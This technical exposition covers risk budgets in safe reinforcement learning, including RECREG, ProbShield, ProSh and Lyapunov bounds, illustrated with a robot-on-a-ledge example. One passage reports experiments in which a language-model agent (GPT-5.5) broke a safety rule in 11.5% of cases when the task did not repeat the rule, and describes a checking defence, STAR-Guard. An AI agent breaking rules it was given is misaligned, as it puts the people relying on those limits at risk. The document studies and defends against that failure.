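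Lowering a share of risk that the current plan doesn't fully use keeps that plan available, and raising a fully used share may allow better ones. The plan therefore never gets worse between rounds, but the algorithm may not find the best allocation. Ono and Williams applied the algorithm to an underwater vehicle that has to map the floor of Monterey Bay over 20 steps, staying as low as possible with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom.

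Later that year, Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, tested the method on 237 random problems. In each, an object moves along a line for ten steps under random disturbances and must stay between two bounds with probability at least 0.95, using as little total control effort as possible. The comparison included two older methods. Ellipsoidal relaxation uses a very cautious bound on the joint probability. Particle Control optimises over a finite number of random samples, so it cannot guarantee that the risk limit is met.

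| Method | Average cost | Computing time | Actual failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Risk Allocation | 0.0906 | 0.33 s | 0.0378 |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.3502 | 0.05 s | below 0.00001 |
| Particle Control | 0.0959 | 212.2 s | 0.0281 |

Ellipsoidal relaxation uses almost none of the permitted risk, and its cost is nearly four times as high. Iterative Risk Allocation still leaves a quarter of the limit unused, probably partly because violations at different steps overlap. An object that has drifted past a bound at one step is often still past it at the next. The test did not include a fixed equal split, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the gain came from moving risk between steps.

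*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares dividing the risk limit to dividing any other scarce resource, and traces the use of Boole's inequality for this to work by Prékopa in 1999. With $M$ constraints at each of $N$ steps, there are $NM$ shares, as *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) points out. Earlier work on covariance steering, which controls the average and spread of a system's state, kept the shares constant, but the 2020 paper optimises them with a two-stage method. Control researchers still use the same decomposition, for instance in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

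### One price for risk at every step

The two papers of 2008 plan a sequence of actions in advance. A policy that reacts to what happens needs a different method, because the risk at step 40 depends on where the agent is by then. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a joint chance constraint is hard to optimise directly, and that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. Ono and colleagues use Boole's inequality to replace it with a limit $\Delta$ on the expected number of unsafe steps:

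$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{N}I_k(x_k)\Bigr]\le\Delta,$$

where $I_k(x_k)$ is 1 if the state at step $k$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. They then add a penalty $\lambda$ to the cost of every unsafe step. For a given $\lambda$, ordinary dynamic programming finds the cheapest policy by working backwards from the last step. A second backward pass computes that policy's "risk-to-go", the expected number of unsafe steps still to come. Raising $\lambda$ never increases the risk-to-go, so a root-finding routine can search for the smallest penalty that meets the limit.

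The designer does not have to divide the risk limit among the steps. The penalty is the same at every step, so the policy takes a risk whenever the saving exceeds it.

In a path-planning test on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, the planned route went through a narrow gap between obstacles when the limit was 10%, through a wider gap at 1% and 0.1%, and on a longer detour at 0.01%. Ono and colleagues also measured how much of the limit a policy actually used, by simulating 10,000 runs for each limit on another map:

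| | Limit of 10% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-to-go | 8.70% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| Simulated failure rate | 8.05% | 0.81% | 0.06% |

The difference between the two rows is the loss from Boole's inequality, apart from sampling error. It is small for the limits of 10% and 1%. The figures for 0.1% are weak evidence, because 0.06% of 10,000 runs is only six failures. The gap between the limit and the risk-to-go arises because the search has a tolerance and because sometimes no penalty produces a policy whose risk-to-go equals the limit.

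A simulated Mars landing shows how large this second loss can be. The lander corrects its course in three stages, by up to 3,000 metres, then 20, then 6, and must avoid rocks and steep slopes on a map of a real Martian site. The aim is to minimise the distance the rover then has to drive to its science targets. With a limit of 1%, the best plan aims near target D and has a failure probability of 0.990% and an expected drive of 637.81 metres. With a limit of 0.1%, it aims near target E, where there are fewer obstacles. The drive is only 7 metres longer, but the failure probability drops to 0.016%, which leaves most of the limit unused. No value of $\lambda$ gives a risk between those of the two plans. Choosing between them at random, with the right odds, could use the whole limit, but the algorithm returns a single deterministic policy.

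The loss from Boole's inequality depends on the task. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compares the Boole-based method with one that handles the joint constraint directly, on a simulated unicycle. It finds that Boole's inequality both overstates the risk of a given policy and leads the optimiser to a different policy. The second effect arises because the sum of per-step risks still counts unsafe steps after a run has failed, when they no longer affect the joint constraint.

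### Three rules for a limit of 0.05

These control methods all assume a known model of the system, but a learning agent often needs a simpler rule that it can apply while it acts. Suppose the accident probability over 100 steps may not exceed $\epsilon=0.05$. Crossing the ten-square ledge carries a risk of 0.096, so no sound rule can permit it. If the ledge is five squares long, the risk is $1-0.99^5\approx0.049$, which is just within the limit. The robot walks over flat floor from step 0 to step 8 and takes its first risky action at step 9.

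The uniform rule gives each step $\epsilon/100=0.0005$. It forbids the crossing, since each ledge step has a hazard of 0.01, twenty times the limit.

A second rule uses the fact that $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$. The limits

$$\epsilon_t=\frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2(t+1)^2}$$

add up to exactly $\epsilon$ over infinitely many steps, so the rule works even if the run never ends. But its limits fall quickly, from 0.0304 at step 0 to 0.0076 at step 1 and 0.0003 at step 9. The first ten steps receive 0.047 of the total 0.05, wherever the danger lies. From step 7 onwards the series is stricter than the uniform rule. It suits an agent that faces its worst danger at the very start.

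Under both rules, the robot loses the risk allowance assigned to the nine steps on flat floor. Under the third rule, the agent keeps a residual budget, which is the accident probability it may incur from now on. Steps without hazard leave this budget unchanged.

| Rule | Limit at step 0 | Limit at step 9 | Permits the five-square crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | no |
| Series | 0.0304 | 0.0003 | no |
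| Residual budget | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |

### Updating the residual budget

Suppose the budget is $b$ and the agent takes an action with hazard $h$. It has an accident now with probability $h$. With probability $1-h$ it survives and goes on with a new budget $b'$. The total risk is $h+(1-h)\,b'$, and setting this equal to $b$ gives

$$b'=\frac{b-h}{1-h}.$$

With $b=0.05$ and $h=0.01$, the new budget is $0.04/0.99\approx0.0404$. It is slightly more than 0.04 because only 99% of runs survive to use it, and $0.99\times0.0404\approx0.04$. The next four ledge steps reduce the budget to 0.0307, 0.0209, 0.0110 and 0.0010, so all five steps fit within the original limit.

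The update can be rearranged as $1-b'=(1-b)/(1-h)$. The survival chance required for the rest of the run, $1-b'$, is therefore the current requirement, $1-b$, divided by the chance of surviving the current step, $1-h$. If every hazard the agent takes fits within its current budget, the survival chance for the whole run is at least $1-\epsilon$. This accounting has no slack, unlike a sum of fixed limits.

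*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) subtracts only the immediate risk and conditions the remaining budget on survival, as in the formula above. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that subtracting the tail risk, which measures all the danger ahead, would count future danger more than once. At the start of the five-square ledge, the tail risk of crossing is 0.049, which already includes the hazards of all five steps. Subtracting it leaves 0.001. One step later, the tail risk of the remaining four steps is 0.039, far more than what is left, so the robot would have to stop in the middle of a crossing that fits within the limit. Subtracting the tail risk at all five steps would take a total of 0.148 from the budget for a crossing that carries a risk of 0.049.

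Tail risk is still useful, because a check on the hazard alone can let the agent reach a state where every action exceeds its remaining budget. On the original ten-square ledge, a robot with a budget of 0.05 has enough for the first five ledge steps. On the sixth square its budget is 0.001, and every available action has a hazard of 0.01. The rule should have stopped the robot earlier, while its budget still covered the way back.

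### RECREG: a limit on tail risk at each step

RECREG is a shielding method, meaning it replaces proposed actions that are too risky. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ to avoid accidents. It can also enforce rules that depend on the past, such as a requirement in the video game Seaquest to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. To do this, it uses an augmented state that records how close the agent is to breaking such rules.

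At each step the task policy proposes an action $a$. The shield works out the probability of ever having an accident if the agent takes $a$ now and follows the backup policy from then on. It permits the action if

$$\Pr(\text{accident at some later time}\mid s_t,\ a\text{ now},\ \pi_{\text{safe}}\text{ afterwards})<\epsilon_t,$$

and otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The limits $\epsilon_t$ add up to at most $\epsilon$.

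This per-step limit applies to tail risk under the backup policy, so it can block an action that has no hazard. For example, stepping from flat floor onto the ledge has no hazard, but its tail risk is 0.01 even if the robot steps straight back off. A uniform limit of 0.0005 therefore forbids the step.

The shielded agent has an accident with probability at most $\epsilon$ for any task policy, provided that the backup policy's tail risk is below $\epsilon$ in every starting state (Theorem 1 in the paper). The backup policy does not have to be the safest possible, but a safer one lets the shield permit more actions.

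The proof splits the run at the last step $t$ at which the shield permitted a task action. If there is no such step, the agent followed the backup policy throughout, and its risk is below $\epsilon$ by assumption. Otherwise, the agent followed the backup policy after step $t$, so its risk from then on is below $\epsilon_t$. For the earlier part of the run, Goodall and Belardinelli use Boole's inequality to bound the risk by $\epsilon_0+\dots+\epsilon_{t-1}$. The total is then at most the sum of all the limits, which is at most $\epsilon$.

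The proof does not fully justify the bound for the earlier part. When the shield permits a task action at step $i$, the limit $\epsilon_i$ also covers any backup actions that follow, up to the next task action. But no limit covers backup actions taken before the first task action. The theorem assumes only that their risk is below $\epsilon$, and the agent may then also incur the risk that the later limits allow.

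Suppose the robot starts on the ledge with five squares to go, so the backup policy's tail risk is 0.049 and the assumption holds. With a uniform limit of 0.0005, the backup policy has to take all five steps. Suppose also that on the far side, running carries a hazard of 0.00049 per step and walking carries none. The shield lets the robot run for the remaining 95 steps, because after any one of them the backup policy could walk. The total accident probability is about 0.092, nearly twice the limit, so the theorem as stated is too strong. It becomes correct if the starting risk under the backup policy must be below $\epsilon_0$ instead of $\epsilon$, since the first limit then covers the opening backup actions. The problem does not arise in a task that starts somewhere harmless, such as flat floor.

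Goodall and Belardinelli call the uniform split "typically overly conservative" and describe the residual budget as a better alternative. On the ten-square ledge, a shield that checks tail risk against the residual budget would let the robot reach the third square, where the budget is 0.0307. Going on and then retreating would take five risky actions, with a risk of 0.049, while retreating at once takes three, with a risk of 0.0297. The shield therefore turns the robot back in time. The robot achieves nothing and uses almost the whole budget, but it stays within the limit.

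Theorem 1 does not cover this rule, because the successive budgets add up to far more than $\epsilon$. The rule can exceed the limit when an action's outcome is random. Suppose an action has no hazard and leads with equal probability to flat floor, where the backup policy has no risk, or to a place where it has a risk of 0.09. The average tail risk is 0.045, so the shield permits the action with a budget of 0.05. The agent then faces a risk of 0.09 if it reaches the risky place, and it may still use its full budget of 0.05 if it reaches flat floor, so the overall risk can reach 0.07. Avoiding this requires different budgets for different next states, as in the related method ProbShield.

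### When no division can work

A limit can hold over an endless run only if the hazards shrink or stop, because a violation is eventually certain if the lower bounds $\epsilon_k$ on the hazard at successive opportunities add up to infinity. This is the theorem of Shen and colleagues described earlier.

The reason is short. The chance of surviving each opportunity is at most $1-\epsilon_k$, and $1-x\le e^{-x}$, so

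$$\Pr(\text{no violation in }n\text{ opportunities})\ \le\ \prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-\epsilon_k)\ \le\ \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\epsilon_k\Bigr).$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as the sum grows without limit, which happens with any fixed positive hazard. A uniform limit therefore makes sense only for a run of known length. The series $6\epsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$ avoids this problem because its terms have a finite sum.

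The theorem makes three strong assumptions: the lower bounds are fixed in advance, the opportunities never run out, and the bounds hold after every safe history. A hazard that is positive only on average is not enough. For example, a robot could toss a coin at the start and then either pace on the ledge forever or stay on flat floor forever. Its average hazard at the first step is 0.005, but it survives forever in half of all runs.

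Shen and colleagues' experiments with language-model agents do not establish such a lower bound. In 11.5% of their matched comparisons, GPT-5.5 broke the safety rule only when the current task description did not repeat it. This rate is an average over 103 test cases, and the hazard could be zero in some of them.

The proposed defence, STAR-Guard, reminds the agent of earlier safety rules and checks its actions before they take effect, to stop the hazard from accumulating further. With it, GPT-5.5 had no such failures in five repetitions of the 103 cases. Even if those 515 trials were independent, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 opportunities is about 44%.

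## How can the allowed risk depend on the state reached?

An action may lead to any of several states. If the agent keeps the same remaining risk budget in all of them, it can exceed the overall limit, so each possible next state needs its own budget.

The agent must then choose actions based on its budget, so the budget becomes part of the state. An augmented state is a pair $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $q$ is the accident probability the agent may still incur. Two robots on the last flat square with budgets of 0.10 and 0.02 are in different augmented states, so a single policy can send the first across the ten-square ledge, at a risk of 0.096, and turn the second back.

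### How ProbShield assigns budgets

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield on this augmented state. Later work calls the method ProbShield. Before learning starts, a computer calculates $\beta(s)$, the lowest accident probability that any policy can achieve from state $s$, or a slight overestimate of it. The agent starts with a budget equal to the designer's limit $p$. Each step then goes as follows:

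1. The agent picks an action $a$ and also a budget $\alpha(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might come next.
2. The shield admits the choice only if it meets two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s')\le q,\qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

3. Chance determines the next state $s'$, and the agent carries on from $(s',\alpha(s'))$.

Here $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. The first condition says that the probability-weighted average of the new budgets may not exceed the current budget. The second prevents the agent from meeting the first by assigning some state a budget lower than any policy could achieve there.

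The same conditions also cover accidents. An unsafe state has $\beta=1$, so it must receive a budget of 1, and an action with hazard $h$ immediately uses up $h$ of the current budget. If the agent gives the same budget $b'$ to all the outcomes it survives, the first condition becomes $h+(1-h)\,b'\le q$. This is the residual-budget update, which ProbShield extends to cases where the surviving outcomes differ.

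Suppose the agent has a budget of 0.05. An action leads to a harmless state with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 to a ledge so icy that even the safest way off carries a risk of 0.2. Writing $x$ for the harmless state's budget and $y$ for the ledge's, the conditions are

$$0.8\,x+0.2\,y\le0.05,\qquad x\ge0,\qquad y\ge0.2.$$

The ledge must receive at least 0.2. Since the agent lands there one time in five, this uses $0.2\times0.2=0.04$ of the budget. The remaining 0.01 has to cover the harmless state, which occurs with probability 0.8, so that state can receive at most $0.01/0.8=0.0125$. The agent may also favour the ledge:

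| Budget on the ledge | Largest budget in the harmless state |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0125 |
| 0.22 | 0.0075 |
| 0.25 | 0 |

The best row depends on where taking risk brings more reward. Raising the allowed risk by 0.05 on the ledge adds as much to the overall risk as raising it by 0.0125 in the harmless state, because the agent is a quarter as likely to reach the ledge.

With a single residual budget, the agent would keep 0.05 in the harmless state, and the total risk could reach 0.08. Requiring the risk to be at most 0.05 in every next state is too strict, because it forbids the action even though the total risk could be as low as 0.04.

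On the ledge, ProbShield allows a risk at least four times the original limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on whose risk it is. An operator running many missions cares about the total number of robots lost, while someone standing below the ledge when the robot arrives cares about the risk from that moment. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* takes the second view, which rules out this action if the limit is a constant 0.05.

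### Why the overall limit holds

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prove that every policy that chooses among the admitted options based on the current augmented state has an accident probability of at most $p$. They show by induction on $n$ that the chance of an accident within $n$ steps, starting from $(s,q)$, never exceeds $q$.

For $n=0$ the chance of an accident is zero in any safe state. Suppose the claim holds for $n$ steps. The chance of an accident within $n+1$ steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the chance of an accident in the $n$ steps that follow. In each next state $s'$ that chance is at most $\alpha(s')$, and the shield keeps the average of these budgets at or below $q$, so the claim also holds for $n+1$ steps. Since the agent starts with $q=p$, its chance of an accident within any number of steps is at most $p$.

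This argument holds for any reward and any policy that chooses among the admitted options. An untrained network that picks among them at random meets the same limit as a trained one, so the guarantee covers training as well as deployment.

The second theorem concerns reward. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy in the augmented problem earns as much as the best policy that respects the limit, even among policies that remember the whole history. If $\beta$ is an overestimate, the lost reward shrinks to zero as the overestimate does, provided that some policy has an accident probability strictly below $p$ (Slater's condition). This condition fails if the limit equals the lowest achievable risk. Even a tiny overestimate at the starting state then exceeds $p$, so the shield has no valid starting point.

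The best policy sometimes has to choose at random between two actions. With a risk limit of 0.05, the robot cannot always cross the ten-square ledge, because crossing carries a risk of 0.096. ProbShield lets it set out with probability 0.52 and stay on flat floor otherwise, which gives an overall risk of $0.52\times0.096\approx0.05$. The ledge receives a risk budget of 0.096 and the floor receives 0, so a robot that stays on the floor may not try the ledge later. Randomizing lets ProbShield use the whole limit, which Ono and colleagues' algorithm cannot do, and ProbShield never needs to mix more than two actions at a step.

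### What the shield has to know in advance

ProbShield requires knowledge of the safety dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities that affect the chance of an accident. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, though most shielding methods make it. The reward can be unknown, and the model of the environment can omit anything irrelevant to safety. In their version of the video game Pacman, the model tracks the positions and directions of the player and the ghost but not the coins, and it still has more than 100,000 states.

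Underestimating $\beta$ destroys the guarantee. The usual method, value iteration, starts with 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly replaces each safe state's value with the lowest average that any action gives. After $k$ rounds, each value is the lowest achievable chance of an accident within $k$ steps, which underestimates the chance over a whole run. In the middle of the ten-square ledge, two rounds give 0.020, but the true figure is 0.049. A shield that used 0.020 would let the agent accept a budget there that it could not keep.

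The method therefore uses algorithms that approach $\beta$ from above as well, such as interval iteration. It also requires every safe state to have at least one action whose average $\beta$ over the next states is no greater than the state's own $\beta$, so the agent always has an admissible choice, however small its remaining budget.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall tested the shield with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and set accident limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The tasks were four grid worlds, Pacman and managing a data buffer. The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training on every task, and in the grid worlds it earned the maximum reward or close to it. It learned much more slowly than unshielded PPO in the two bridge-crossing grids, where the shortest route runs through lava and the agent has to find the bridge or a way round.

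ProbShield was compared with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for accidents, and CPO, which constrains each update of the policy. Both appeared to learn the constraint but struggled to earn reward. They were at a disadvantage because the limits were strict and because they had to learn about danger from experience, whereas ProbShield started with the safety dynamics. When the researchers relaxed the limit to 0.5 and averaged over three runs, CPO reached the best policy in the simpler bomb grid and the data-buffer task, though more slowly than ProbShield, while PPO-Lagrangian still failed in both.

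### A simpler shield earns more

A theorem about the best policy does not guarantee that a learner will find that policy. Goodall and Belardinelli tested ProbShield against the exact version of RECREG, which is also given the transition probabilities. RECREG's shield only permits or replaces a proposed action, so the agent does not have to assign budgets to next states.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: return | ProbShield: safety |
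|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 0.96 | −21.355 | 0.951 | −25.964 | 0.990 |
| BridgeCrossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
| ColourBombV2 | 0.99 | 26.294 | 0.997 | 19.046 | 0.985 |
| MiniPacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

RECREG achieved a higher return than ProbShield in all four environments. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's augmented action space, which grows quickly with the number of actions and possible next states. They ran ProbShield with a discretisation setting of 20. If that means 20 budget levels for each next state, an action with four possible next states has $20^4=160{,}000$ possible budget assignments.

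Their explanation fits the theory. With an exact $\beta$ and the same limit, ProbShield's best policy has at least as high a return as any policy that RECREG could safely find, so a lower return must come from rounding the budgets or from failing to learn the best policy.

ProbShield and RECREG may have faced different limits, though. The hyperparameters list a single safety bound of 0.01 for ProbShield, but the task allowed an accident probability of 0.04 in MediaStreaming and 0.05 in BridgeCrossing. If ProbShield used 0.01 in both, its problem was harder. In MediaStreaming the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty and loses a point each time it uses the fast refill, so a stricter limit directly lowers the return. ProbShield's measured safety of 0.990 there matches a bound of 0.01. The two methods also used different learners, PPO with neural networks for ProbShield and tables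 of values for RECREG. ColourBombV2 and MiniPacman are better tests of the explanation, since both methods faced a limit of 0.01 there and RECREG still earned more.

Neither method met every safety requirement. RECREG's safety rate in MediaStreaming was 0.951 against a required 0.96, and ProbShield's in ColourBombV2 was 0.985 against 0.99. Goodall and Belardinelli count both as satisfying the constraint up to empirical error. Each shortfall is about one standard error, so chance could account for it. RECREG's shortfall might also be systematic if the experiment used the residual budget, because the risk under that rule can exceed the limit when outcomes are random. The paper gives two requirements for ColourBombV2, 0.99 with the results and 0.975 in the environment description, and ProbShield would meet the second.

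### Budgets without a known model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts the idea to an agent that does not know the transition probabilities. Its method, ProSh, limits the expected discounted total of a safety cost instead of the accident probability. It replaces $\beta$ with a learned backup critic $Q_b(s,a)$, which estimates the lowest expected future cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

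The agent now attaches a budget $y$ to each action, and a formula divides it among the next states. If the agent takes action $a$ and arrives in $s'$, its new budget is

$$x'=y-Q_b(s,a)+Q_b(s').$$

$Q_b(s')$ is the estimated lowest cost from $s'$, with the discount factor included. Every next state therefore receives its own estimated minimum plus the same surplus, $y-Q_b(s,a)$.

In the icy ledge example, with a cost of 1 for an accident, no discounting and a perfect critic, the action's lowest expected cost is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. A budget of 0.05 therefore leaves a surplus of 0.01. ProSh gives the harmless state 0.01 and the ledge 0.21, which average to 0.05 when weighted by probability. ProbShield would also allow this division, but its agent could instead choose 0.0125 and 0.2, or 0 and 0.25. ProSh's agent chooses only one number for each action, so it cannot move the surplus to the outcome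 where it would add the most reward.

This helps to explain why the proof that shielding preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments, where each action leads to a single next state and the allowed risk doesn't need to be divided. For random outcomes, the paper suggests learning a "risk-worthiness" function to guide the division.

The shield adjusts the policy's action probabilities. It raises any action's budget that is below the critic's estimate, then averages the budgets, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If the average is within the current budget $x$, the shield leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise, it mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, just often enough to bring the average down to $x$. With a budget of 0.05 and a policy that always crosses the ten-square ledge, the shield would turn the robot back in 48% of runs. If the budget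 is below the estimated minimum for the state, the agent always takes the action with the lowest estimated cost.

Both of ProbShield's conditions now hold only approximately, because the critic may be wrong. Let $\Delta$ be its largest error over all states and actions, and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs. If the starting budget $x_0$ is large enough for the critic to consider the task feasible, the expected cost of any shielded policy is at most

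$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

With $\gamma_c=0.99$, the allowance for error is $200\Delta$. To keep it below 1, the critic must be accurate to within 0.005 everywhere. One badly estimated state determines $\Delta$, so a small average error is not enough. The training procedure can leave a margin by starting each run with less than the full budget, but a designer who does not know $\Delta$ cannot tell how large the margin should be. The bound is weakest early in training, when the critic has been trained on little data. The paper does not develop a margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy, leaving that for future work.

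### Counting costs already incurred

Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, also adds a budget to the state. According to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the budget is the safety cost the agent may still incur in the current run, and the method uses it to reshape the learner's objective. Past costs determine the remaining budget, so the agent cannot choose to have a larger budget in one possible future than in another.

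In an example from the ProSh paper, the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best policy under that limit picks each of two actions half the time, and its expected cost and expected reward are both 0.5. A budget that applies to every run rules this policy out, because one of its possible runs costs more than 0.5.

Likewise, if a fall into the pit costs 1 and the limit on each run is 0.05, the robot is not allowed to take either the ledge or the margin. Counting the hazard of each step as a cost would avoid this, but the robot would have to know the hazards. Sauté RL is better suited to costs that build up gradually, such as time spent above a speed limit, than to a single rare disaster.

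Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli compared ProSh with a PPO version of Sauté RL and four other methods on six simulated robot tasks, using three random seeds per method. Two of the tasks limit the robot's speed, and the other four penalise leaving an area or touching hazards.

| Task | Limit on cost | ProSh | PPO with Sauté RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 10 | within the limit throughout | safe, with less reward than ProSh |
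| Hopper | 10 | within the limit throughout | safe, with the highest reward of all methods |
| Point Circle | 10 | within the limit after the first few steps | safe, with less reward than ProSh |
| Car Circle | 10 | within the limit after the first few steps | safe, with less reward than ProSh |
| Point Goal | 5 | average within the limit, but not consistently safe | safe, with very little reward |
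| Car Goal | 5 | over the limit only when the spread between runs counts | safe, with very little reward |

The abstract describes ProSh as safe even during training, "as shown in the experiments". The results in the last four rows fall short of that claim, but ProSh stayed closer to the limits than most of its rivals, and on the two Goal tasks it was the safest method that earned more than a negligible reward. Sauté RL earned less reward on most tasks partly because it has a stricter requirement. It aims to keep every run within the limit, while ProSh aims to keep only the average within it.

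### One bound for each state

A learner can derive a fixed bound for each state instead of carrying a budget from step to step. This requires a measure of future danger and a way to relate the bounds to the overall limit.

The reconnaissance-and-planning method of Maeda and colleagues first learns a threat function, which estimates the future danger of taking an action and then following a baseline policy. A second learner then seeks reward using only actions whose threat is below a threshold. In the icy ledge example, the threat is 0.04 if the baseline is the safest possible policy. A threshold of 0.05 permits the action, but the designer still has to work out how much the agent may risk after it lands in the harmless state.

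Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive such bounds from a single total. Control engineers use a Lyapunov function to track a quantity, such as energy, that a stable system never gains. In this paper the quantity is the safety cost still to come. Let $d(x)$ be the immediate safety cost in state $x$ and $d_0$ the limit on the expected total. A function $L$, equal to 0 once the run has ended, then gives a bound for each state. A policy $\pi$ respects these bounds if, in every state,

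$$d(x)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,L(x')\le L(x),\qquad\text{with } L(x_0)\le d_0.$$

The immediate cost at any state $x$ plus the expected bound at the next state must not exceed $L(x)$, the bound at $x$. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that the expected cumulative cost from $x$ is at most $L(x)$, and so at most $d_0$ from the initial state.

For the five-square ledge with a limit of 0.05, let $L$ be 0.049 on the near side and the first ledge square, then 0.039, 0.030, 0.020 and 0.010 on the next four squares, and 0 on the far side. A robot that crosses satisfies the inequality at every step. A robot that paces violates it, because going back from the second square to the first has a hazard of 0.01 and leads, if the robot survives, to a bound of 0.049. Together these make 0.059, which exceeds the second square's bound of 0.039. A number on each square therefore separates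 crossing from pacing with a one-step check, which labelling squares as safe or unsafe could not do.

With the same numbers, the inequality also forbids a robot on the first ledge square from stepping back onto the floor, because it would regain the full bound of 0.049 there and could set out again. A fixed bound for each state does not reflect the risk the agent has already taken. Under ProbShield, the robot could return with its reduced budget of 0.039, which is too small for another crossing.

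A designer could write down these values only by knowing the crossing policy beforehand. Chow and colleagues instead start from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already meets the limit. Its own expected cost is a valid $L$, but often a restrictive one. For a baseline that stays on flat floor, it is zero on every floor square, so no policy may step onto the ledge. They therefore add an extra allowance $\epsilon(x)$ to the cost of each state before computing the baseline's total:

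$$L_\epsilon(x)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t d(x_t)+\epsilon(x_t)\ \Big|\ \pi_B,\ x\Bigr].$$

The allowances $\epsilon(x)$ divide up the part of $d_0$ that the baseline leaves unused, and they can be larger in some states than in others. In state $x$, an action may raise the risk by up to $\epsilon(x)$ compared with the baseline's choice.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which such bounds still admit an optimal policy. In each state, the allowance is $2\bar T D_{\max}$ times the total variation distance between the baseline and optimal policies, where $\bar T$ is the greatest possible length of a run and $D_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step. The distance is 0 if the policies choose actions with the same probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. The allowance cannot exceed the unused part of the limit divided by $\bar T$ in any state, and a second condition can tighten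 this requirement.

In the room, $\bar T$ is 100, $D_{\max}$ is 0.01 and the whole 0.05 is unused. The largest permitted allowance is therefore 0.0005, the same as the uniform limit per step, and the two policies may differ by at most 0.00025 in any state. A baseline that stays on the floor and an optimal policy that crosses differ by 1 on the last flat square, so the theorem does not guarantee that the method could find the crossing. The safety argument does not require the two policies to be close. Any policy that satisfies the inequality meets the limit, even if the bounds are too tight to include the best policy.

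## Does a safe policy have to change its behaviour over time?

A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities whenever the agent is in the same state, so it is easy to store and learn. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* that if avoiding accidents is the only aim, a single stationary policy gives the best possible chance of permanent safety from every state.

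The answer changes when the agent must also reach a target while keeping its accident probability within a limit. The paper's main theorem shows that the probability of reaching the target can then be higher under a policy that varies with the step number than under the best stationary policy, by a margin arbitrarily close to 1.

### Three states and one risky action

The proof uses an example with three states: a start, a target and an accident. The agent cannot leave the target or the accident state. At the start, it can stay there by waiting or take a risky action, which leaves it at the start with probability 0.9, takes it to the target with probability $0.1(1-\beta)$ and causes an accident with probability $0.1\beta$. With $\beta=0.2$, the last two probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02. The run never ends, and the accident probability may not exceed 0.16.

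A stationary policy takes the risky action with the same probability $q$ at every step. If $q$ is above zero, the agent leaves the start sooner or later, and its accident probability is

$$\frac{0.02\,q}{0.08\,q+0.02\,q}=0.2.$$

The $q$ cancels, so a policy that takes the risky action once in a million steps is as likely to end in an accident as one that always takes it, though it takes longer to do so. Any stationary policy that ever takes the risky action therefore exceeds the limit. The only permitted stationary policy is to wait forever, which never reaches the target.

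The agent does better if it tosses a biased coin once, before the first step. With probability 0.8 it keeps taking the risky action until it leaves the start, and with probability 0.2 it waits forever. Its accident probability is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, exactly the limit, and it reaches the target with probability $0.8\times0.8=0.64$.

For other values of $\beta$, the theorem sets the limit at $\beta(1-\beta)$ and the chance of committing at $1-\beta$, so the lottery reaches the target with probability $(1-\beta)^2$. With $\beta=0.01$, its margin over the best stationary policy is 0.98, but raising the limit from 0.0099 to 0.01 would permit the stationary policy that always acts, which reaches the target with probability 0.99. The margin is so large because stationary policies can only have an accident probability of 0 or $\beta$ here, and the limit is just below $\beta$.

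The robot at the ten-square ledge faces the same difficulty if it has unlimited time and a risk limit of 0.05. If its chance of setting out from the last flat square is fixed and positive, it will eventually try to cross, with a risk of 0.096.

### The same odds, step by step

The agent does not need to remember a coin toss to get these odds. Derman and Strauch showed in 1966 that for any policy there is a Markov policy with the same probability of each state and action at every step. In the example, we can find it by counting runs. At step $t$, the committed runs still at the start make up a fraction $0.8\times0.9^t$ of all runs, and the waiting runs make up 0.2. The chance that an agent still at the start takes the risky action is therefore

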